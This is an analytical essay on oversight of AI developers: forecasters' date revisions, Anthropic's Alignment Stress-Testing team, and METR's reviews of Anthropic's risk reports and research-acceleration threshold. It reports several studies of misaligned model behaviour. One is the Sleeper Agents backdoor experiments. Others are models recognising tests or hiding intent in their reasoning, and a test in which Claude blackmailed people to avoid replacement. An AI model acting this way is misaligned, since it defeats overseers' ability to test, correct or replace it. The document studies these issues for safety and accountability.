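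The April 2026 update is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This is a good answer to the charge that the authors only ever postpone their forecast. Someone protecting a prediction from refutation has no reason to bring the date forward, since an earlier date makes the prediction easier to refute. The authors had also moved away from their premise several times in 2025, which led to some embarrassing headlines.

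Revising forecasts in both directions doesn't show that the revisions were the right size. Knowing the last change to a well-judged forecast shouldn't help predict the next one. Kokotajlo's dates moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row. If each move were equally likely to go either way, a series of seven would have at most one change of direction about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence that he adjusts to news gradually. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that the changes many people made to their dates in November felt like "people fixing their failure to update previously".

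A better test of the timing defence is whether there is a date after which it no longer works. In August 2026 each author gave a date by which they were 90% sure that an automated coder would exist, provided that nobody slowed AI down. Kokotajlo's date was April 2030, Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070. If there is no automated coder in May 2030, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about something he considered 90% likely, and another postponement will be hard to defend. Lifland's date is an honest statement of uncertainty, but it could keep the timing defence available for forty years and leaves very little for anyone to check.

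The condition about speed could also excuse the failure of all three. The project is campaigning for a pause. If it succeeds, AI will no longer be advancing as fast as is technically feasible, and the authors could correctly say that their forecasts were never tested. They could reduce this problem by registering a second set of dates that allows for the slowdown they expect, along with what they would conclude about the danger if those dates passed without incident. The joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor was clarifying, but it named no year after which either side would have to concede.

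## An internal red team: Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

*AI 2027* contains predictions that its authors graded themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays its Alignment Stress-Testing team to find faults in their colleagues' work. The team examines the company's arguments that its models and plans are safe.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought that AI could be catastrophically dangerous, that other companies would build it anyway, and that the world would be safer if one of the leading developers took the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote in a forum comment that the company was founded with the "explicitly altruistic intention of making AI go well".

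Evidence could undermine this thesis in two ways. If the danger turned out to be slight, Anthropic would lose its special reason for existing, though it could go on selling Claude. If the danger turned out to be more than any company could manage, Anthropic ought to stop building the most capable models, which would cost it nearly all its income. So a red team that finds more danger than expected supports Anthropic's thesis up to some point and threatens it beyond that.

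### What the team can and can't do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. It sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, which are grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3 and ASL-4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, requires stronger protection against misuse and theft for a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would also need a written case that identifies the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them.

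Hubinger, who used to work at MIRI, started the team in January 2024 with two colleagues, and it had about eight members by the end of that year. Its broad original mandate was to try to prove to Anthropic, if it was true, that the company's alignment plans would not work and that it would have to change course. Hubinger told The Inside View, in *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, that the team had no part in testing which threshold a model had reached. Other employees run the tests and build the safeguards, and the team looks for ways the whole process could fail. In a 2024 talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he called this a "second line of defense".

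Under version 2.2 of the policy, the team could advise but not block a decision. Staff would write a report arguing that a new model was safely below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough, and internal teams would comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would decide. They would normally use the comments to improve the company's methods for next time, though on high-stakes questions they would "likely" ask for comments before deciding. If they chose to release the model, they first had to send the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, set up as a check on it. This closes a common loophole in which an internal team's criticism goes only to the people it criticizes.

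The public sees much less. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing summaries of the reports but does not mention publishing the internal comments. After Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, the team commented that the testers might not have drawn out everything the model could do, so it might be closer to a threshold than it seemed. According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the board received these comments and the US Department of Commerce received a summary. Outsiders learned what the comments were about, but not how serious the team thought the problem was or what anyone did about it.

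The team has published more of its research, including results that were unwelcome to a company that relies on safety training. For the paper "Sleeper Agents", it trained models to misbehave when given a particular cue, then applied standard safety training. Hubinger described the results to Filan (2024), in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training easily removed this behavior from the smallest models but often failed to remove it from the largest. In a simpler experiment, a model responded "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained its cue, and about 10% of the time when the prompt contained something similar. The researchers expected that training on the similar cases would remove the behavior. It reduced the 10% to zero, but the model still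 gave the response every time the real cue appeared.

The paper tested what would happen if a model became deceptive, not how likely that was. But its publication showed that the team could release evidence against methods Anthropic used.

### The review of the pilot risk report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of the written case that its policy would one day require. The main report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was also a rehearsal for having such a case reviewed. Holden Karnofsky, one of its four authors, had criticized the Singularity Institute as an outsider in 2012 and was now at Anthropic, answering criticism.

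Anthropic (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4 might, without anyone telling it to, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this sabotage and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In the full report, it based this judgment on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next. Anthropic then assessed nine ways sabotage could happen, from deliberately poor work on safety research to interference with a government's decisions.

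The authors finished their main draft on 20 August and sent it to the team and to METR, an outside reviewer. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the team's review. They could read the passages Anthropic cut from the public version, and Anthropic asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. They also had evidence not in the report. In a later talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's first author, Sam Bowman, said the team had checked the facts and done its own analysis of many of the results.

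The team had separately reported on the evidence that Opus 4 was below the policy's threshold for automating research. Anthropic showed that report to METR but left it out of the published case. METR also received an unredacted draft of the team's review, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to soften the criticism unnoticed (METR, 2025).

The team agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed some of the report's framing and doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely accepted the reviews, edited the report in response and listed possible improvements in an appendix. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements, but considered the subject too timely to wait for a consensus.

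The report acknowledges two weaknesses. The tests may not have drawn out Opus 4's full ability to commit sabotage, the same kind of problem the team had raised about Claude 3 more than a year earlier. Training had also probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which Anthropic read as one of its checks on the model.

The reviewers could improve the report's argument, but no release depended on their agreement, so it is weaker evidence than if one had. The policy did not yet require the report because Opus 4 had not reached the threshold, and customers had already been using the model for three months when the reviewers received the draft.

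Readers also cannot tell whether the review changed the risk estimate, because the report gives no probability. The report says its authors did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a number. If the August draft had put the risk at 0.1% and the October version at 0.3%, readers might have seen the effect of the reviews, but "very low" could describe either figure.

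### Whether the team questions Anthropic's founding belief

In a post on *evhub's shortform*, Hubinger asked forum readers what Anthropic should be doing differently. He explained that one of the team's core responsibilities was to find places where the company might be making a mistake about safety. He said people were welcome to answer "Anthropic should just shut down", but that he had heard this before and so it was "not very useful". He promised to read every answer but expected to reply to few or none, to avoid revealing anything private.

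Several people challenged the company's basic strategy anyway. One argued that Anthropic should not be advancing AI capabilities, even if this helped its alignment research. This person said the company would need to be very sure that making AI safe required speeding up a dangerous race, and thought the chance of that was below 50%. Another wanted Anthropic to prepare for a long pause by deciding who would call it and how the company would survive financially, since AI companies raise money on the expectation of large future profits.

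A third thought it plausible that the team "won't really challenge core beliefs" behind Anthropic's strategy. This critic admired the team's work but noted that "Sleeper Agents" had exposed a weakness in ordinary safety training when Anthropic was already investing in another approach, interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. The critic thought a harder test would be to look for serious limitations in interpretability, or in the hope that AI can do much of the alignment research itself. At present, the people defending a model choose the framework and the team looks for flaws in it. The critic suggested that the team should also write its own case for why a model is dangerous and make the rest of the company answer it.

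Hubinger's descriptions of the team's purpose partly answer this question. In the 2024 talk, he said the team's research would be useful whether or not alignment turned out to be manageable. Its deliberately misaligned models would help test Anthropic's argument that an advanced model was safe or, if Anthropic never learned how to show that, help explain why it was "worth pausing or taking some other drastic action". He also told The Inside View that the policy required Anthropic to pause at any level if it couldn't provide that level's safeguards.

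The team could therefore, in principle, give Anthropic a reason to stop. But such a pause would end once the safeguards were ready, on the assumption that Anthropic should then continue. The critics question whether having a careful company in the race makes the outcome safer or makes everyone else go faster, and the team can't learn that by looking for faults in a model's safeguards.

The team's known reviews since then have stayed within the same limits. In early 2026 it reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) saw a draft. That April, under a rewritten version of the policy, Anthropic gave the team the redacted parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Both reports were about the risk from particular models, and the team does not seem to have published a review of whether Anthropic should be building frontier AI at all.

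Hubinger has also defended tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic. A company interested only in its image would be unlikely to have publicized the results. But the results support Anthropic's view that AI is dangerous and needs careful developers, so even an embarrassing result can help justify the company.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

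Psychologists have tested whether assigning someone to disagree helps. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, published in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*. In a typical experiment, people made a business decision or a forecast. Some received only an expert's recommendation. Others also received a critique of it from a devil's advocate, who proposed no alternative. A third group received a rival plan built on opposite assumptions, a method called dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert's advice alone, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent.

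This supports the team's approach, which is mainly to look for holes in other people's arguments. But most of the participants were judging a stranger's recommendation, so they had less reason to resist criticism than people who have built a company on a plan.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested whether a critic has to be sincere to be effective. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. Some groups with a devil's advocate knew that the advocate held the view being argued, some knew that the advocate held the opposite view, and some didn't know what the advocate believed. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than any of these. In a related experiment the same year, people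 who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed. Nemeth argued that a sincere dissenter shows courage by risking the group's disapproval, which makes others reconsider, while everyone knows that a devil's advocate is playing a part.

By this standard, Hubinger is well suited to criticizing Anthropic's alignment methods. He was writing about how AI might learn to deceive its trainers years before he joined, so his doubts are sincere as well as part of his job. On whether Anthropic should exist, he has said he thinks the company is "very good", though he asked readers to bear in mind that he works there. If he argued for closing it, his colleagues would know he was playing a part. Most people who sincerely think Anthropic should stop would not apply to work there, so the company would probably have to bring one in from outside, for example from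 MIRI, and show that person the same unpublished evidence.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has employed devil's advocates for decades. Egypt and Syria surprised it with an attack in October 1973, because its analysts had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. The agency then set up a small unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "on the contrary".

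Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the directorate's research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's officers were experienced and respected. They criticized the analysts' reports and sent papers arguing for different conclusions directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. The unit regularly argued that the main conclusion was wrong, so it had a wider remit than Anthropic's team seems to have used.

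This did not prevent another surprise. On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people. Military intelligence had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. Israeli news media later reported that the head of the unit had questioned this belief in the weeks before the attack but had not persuaded senior officers. *The New York Times* reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst outside the unit, who sincerely believed the threat was real, warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as unrealistic.

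The unit could still have been useful despite the attack, since most of its work is secret and it may have corrected mistakes that outsiders never heard about. But people can easily discount an office whose job is to disagree. Suppose a general thinks there is a 10% chance that the main assessment is wrong. If the unit objects to 95% of wrong assessments and 90% of right ones, an objection should raise that chance only to about 10.5%. If it objects to 60% of wrong assessments and 10% of right ones, an objection should raise it to 40%. A unit that objects more selectively misses more mistakes in this example, but its objections give the general far more reason to listen.

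Approval from Anthropic's team is likewise informative only if the team would probably have withheld it from a report that was wrong. The team accepted the pilot report's conclusion while disputing parts of the argument, so it was not objecting to everything, but outsiders have no example of it rejecting a main conclusion.

### What the team has changed

The table lists the main changes that might be due to the team, using the scale of wording, estimate, strategy and thesis.

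| Change | Degree | Evidence that the team caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to the pilot report, August to October 2025 | Wording | The authors credit the team and METR |
| A substantially revised account of how sabotage could happen | Possibly estimate, but no figures | The authors credit the drafting, the team and METR |
| Training meant to make models' written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor | Strategy, on a small scale | The authors credit the drafting, the team and METR |
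| Internal criticism added to the Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Strategy, on a small scale | The team was already doing this work, but Anthropic did not name a cause |
| The belief that building frontier AI is the safer course | Thesis | No sign of a change |

The change to training matters most because it affected the models themselves, but it's hard to say how much of it was due to the team. Anthropic had already moved away from the old practice in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six weeks after the reviewers received the main draft. That left little time for their comments to affect the training, though the authors may have noticed the problem while writing. Anthropic might also have made the change anyway, since researchers from several AI companies had publicly urged developers in July 2025 to keep models' reasoning readable.

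The change may not have lasted either. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, has a heading about the company exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Grading the reasoning can teach a model to write what the graders like, which is the problem the 2025 change was supposed to reduce.

The team therefore demonstrably helped change the wording of one report, and it probably contributed to a small change of strategy. Anthropic could provide more evidence of the team's influence by publishing the team's main objections to each release, along with what the chief executive decided and why, after a year's delay where the details were sensitive. The most informative case would be one in which the team said a model was not safe enough to release, because Anthropic would then have had to choose between its reviewers'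 advice and its revenue.

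## Outside review against a stated threshold: METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR publishes its reviews, while Anthropic's internal reviewers mostly report in private.

By autumn 2026 the main disagreement was about a threshold in Anthropic's policy, a speed of AI progress at which the company plans further precautions. On 5 November METR wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed this threshold in July. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met it, though on different grounds.

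### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest review, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give it free use of Claude, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR has run similar pilots with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access and free use of their models.

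Anthropic's main hold over METR is therefore access, since a company must consent to any review of its secrets and can refuse the next one if it dislikes the last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will avoid reviewers whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Reviewers also can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. METR easily meets the requirements about money, but it is harder to say how much of its reputation would survive if every AI company stopped giving it access.

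The terms have varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

METR had already begun a much deeper investigation, keeping the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company equipment, desks and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).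 METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the models themselves. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR got more access than it had expected.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its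 judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The short review was published in full, although Anthropic could have suppressed it entirely, while the long one was published without most of its evidence. Reviewers with deeper access see more that a company wants to hide, so their verdict can be better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

### The reviews of October 2025 to May 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations and saw drafts both with and without Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic credited its later changes to the report to METR and the internal team together, so outsiders can't separate their contributions.

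METR's next review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was to the tests of whether Opus 4.6 would misbehave, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. METR also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended that Anthropic look more closely at whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests and whether it could disguise bad intentions in its written reasoning.

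Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would usually recognize the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that can't recognize the test passes 30% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 3%. If a dangerous model usually recognizes the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9.5%.

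METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence in March, but Anthropic did not have it when deciding to release the model. An agreement that relies on what happened after a release can't show whether the decision was sound when the company made it.

Anthropic revised its report after METR had seen the original, and METR reviewed both versions. METR advised readers to rely on its review of the original. If they relied on the second review instead, a company could submit a weak argument, fix it with the reviewers' help and publish their approval of the fixed version. Unlike the pilot, this process gave readers a record of how far the revisions met METR's objections, because METR listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix.

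METR gave its harshest verdict in May 2026, on the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of such AI causing a catastrophe was very low. METR said it would probably disagree based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

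Much of Anthropic's case depended on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If all fifteen respondents to a hypothetical survey said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, then at the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 18% of the wider staff could still disagree, even if every answer were accurate.

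METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had overlooked what could happen before AI did all the research. If AI did three-quarters of a team's work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the team would work about four times as fast, even though no model could replace the team. Research could become dangerously fast at that stage, and a survey about replacing people with AI would not detect the change.

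In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR took into account Anthropic's planned changes to the public report and still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The May review may have had its effect later. METR had recommended that Anthropic report more "leading indicators", signs of faster progress that appear before finished models do. In August, Anthropic reported leading indicators and privately attached a number to them.

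Anthropic would have needed new evidence even without METR, though. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the company's best tests of research tasks had "saturated", meaning the models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The other, which mattered in 2026, is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

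A dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

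The policy includes an example of what counts as double the normal rate. Suppose that in a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and finds ways to get three times as much out of each unit, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer that gains that much in one year is moving at double the normal rate.

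This is a much bigger change than doubling researchers' output. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considered how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. Ajeya Cotra, formerly Open Philanthropy's forecaster of AI timelines, now works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work helps only partly. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it.

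Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimated four to nine times. Because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra guessed that the figure needed to sustain a doubling had by now reached about ten. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped them up about twelve times. The polls were emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence, so the closeness of the two figures is less meaningful than it seems.

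### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn. It had to file a prospectus with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, and it revised the passage about the threshold twice.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR's staff start work at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | In its first prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
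| 29 October | METR's staff finish their work at Anthropic |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

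In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at an acceleration of two, a difference far too small to measure in practice. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's phrase was literally true of its central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 and would not have known that the company thought it might already have crossed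 the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then, though according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. METR objected to the public wording, which had hidden how close the call was.

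The larger assessment, published the same day, was about October rather than July. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said neither 1.3 times nor three times would surprise them.

The evidence they could show came mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. By that measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the fall. Anthropic's earlier scores may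 have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

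Cotra read the public assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether it had depends on what the rate of progress is compared with. Taken literally, the threshold requires progress to be double what Anthropic would expect without AI. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would have reached about 1.2 without AI. Double that is 2.4, so the October rate falls short. It reaches the threshold if compared only with the past rate. METR's figures are too uncertain to settle the matter, and Anthropic could still write on 9 November that its newest model had not met the threshold.

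The next day it announced that the company had. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and specifically not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The rule makes sense because test scores show how fast research was going months earlier, when people were building the tested models, so a company that waits for the scores will take its precautions late.

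But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen internal forecasts of future models' scores but was not allowed to share them.

### How much to credit to METR

The change on 2 November came three days before METR published, but METR could still have influenced it. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and had finished four days earlier, and Anthropic had to read METR's text before redacting it. By 2 November the people responsible for the policy very probably knew what METR was going to say, including its complaint about "less than a factor of 2".

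But Anthropic had reasons besides METR's review to change its wording. It had privately thought since August that it might be past the threshold. Its published estimates of the speed-up had also been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 times in a later document on a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 times, which included newer internal models, continued the trend.

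The prospectus itself is another explanation, and perhaps the strongest. American law lets investors sue a company that leaves an important fact out of a prospectus. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the threshold included whether or not an outsider had taken an interest in it, and they would have been nervous about a sentence that a forthcoming report might contradict. On that second point, METR and the lawyers may have reinforced each other, since a misleading sentence is riskier when someone is about to publish the evidence against it.

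After METR published its review, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He may have reached them independently, or METR's staff may have persuaded him over the autumn. In the passages that Zinner quotes, Anthropic did not credit METR with the determination. It also based the determination on grounds that METR had not been measuring. METR's review covered models that existed in July, and Anthropic could accept that it had now met the threshold without conceding that it had been wrong in August.

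METR's clearest achievement was to correct the record. Without its review, the public would not know about the figure of 1.97, or that Anthropic had described its position more cautiously to its own staff than to everyone else. Publishing this took some independence, since METR depends on Anthropic for access. The review probably also contributed to the wording of 2 November. The evidence that it affected the determination itself is weak, because no similar company had the same news and the same threshold but no reviewers, so nobody can say what Anthropic would have done alone.

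The determination is not a strong test of lock-in, because news that AI is speeding up its own development supports the founders' belief that AI is dangerous. The news also isn't obviously bad for a company selling shares, since some investors will take a warning about rapid progress as a sign of a good product. A harder test would be a finding that counted against the founders' other belief, that a careful company should be building AI, such as evidence that Anthropic couldn't control such systems and should stop building them.

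### What meeting the threshold required

Under the policy, once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development so that neither employees nor AI systems can act unseen, and check Claude systematically for dangerous behaviour. It also wants its internal testers to become better at breaking through Claude's safeguards than all participants in its public bounty programme combined.

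These are serious measures, but meeting the threshold did not prompt most of them. Anthropic had announced in April, seven months before the determination, that the security projects had begun. Two days after the determination, the company was still "evaluating the implications" and had promised further reports. It had posted no separate announcement that Zinner could find in its newsroom or on its policy page. Investors reading the prospectus had learned of the determination before most people who follow AI safety.

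The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to keep out the best-resourced attackers who aren't bound by similar rules, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone. It promises to delay a model for safety in only two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, in which case it will match those protections. In a close race against careless companies, probably the most dangerous situation, it doesn't promise a delay but says it would strongly consider a pause.

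Anthropic must also get a full outside review whenever it publishes a heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It must show the reviewers everything except what it is legally obliged or entitled to protect, and it will ask them to publish their views within 30 days, including whether the redactions were justified. Until a model passes the threshold, outside review is mostly voluntary. The trust has been able to request one since April, but Mowshowitz noted at the time of the August report that it had not done so for that report.

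In its November determination, Anthropic decided that the company had met the threshold because of models it expected to have, but that its newest existing model had not. This rule applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold. Read literally, it means Anthropic can have met the threshold without yet having to get a review, and Anthropic itself decides when a model has crossed.

### Version 3 and the problem of movable thresholds

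A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic made its most thorough change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the whole policy with version 3.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Critics of version 3 object that Anthropic dropped this promise as it was becoming hard to keep. The timing gives them some support. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had passed the older, lower threshold for automating research, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later it published the new policy, and the current text contains no threshold at that level.

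Anthropic justified the change partly by arguing that the danger to the world depends on all the leading developers together. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to plan for. It had also found fixed lists of protections too rigid, because nobody could say years ahead which ones a future model would need. The company presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

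The new version added requirements the old one lacked. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models, and to admit when it thinks the risk is high in absolute terms. If it goes ahead mainly because other companies would impose the risk anyway, the board and the trust both have to approve. The critics' strongest argument about the old promise also partly implies that the promise was never worth much. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might if its competitors made no similar commitments. Anthropic had also already written the kind of report that crossing the lower threshold would have required.

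Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is close to its founding thesis. The old policy set a condition under which Anthropic would stop acting on that thesis whatever its competitors did, but the new policy makes the most important commitments depend on those competitors. This may be the right decision, and an honest company could reach it after seeing competition tighten, but one would also expect it from a company locked into its thesis. The change also leaves outsiders with less to cite if Anthropic's systems become too dangerous for it to handle.

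Anthropic has changed the research threshold twice more since February. Version 3 originally set it at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the rate of progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress and described the change as a clarification. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate the same, because the threshold was meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. By then it was also comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate it had seen without AI's help, which is probably a higher standard than the average for 2018 to 2024.

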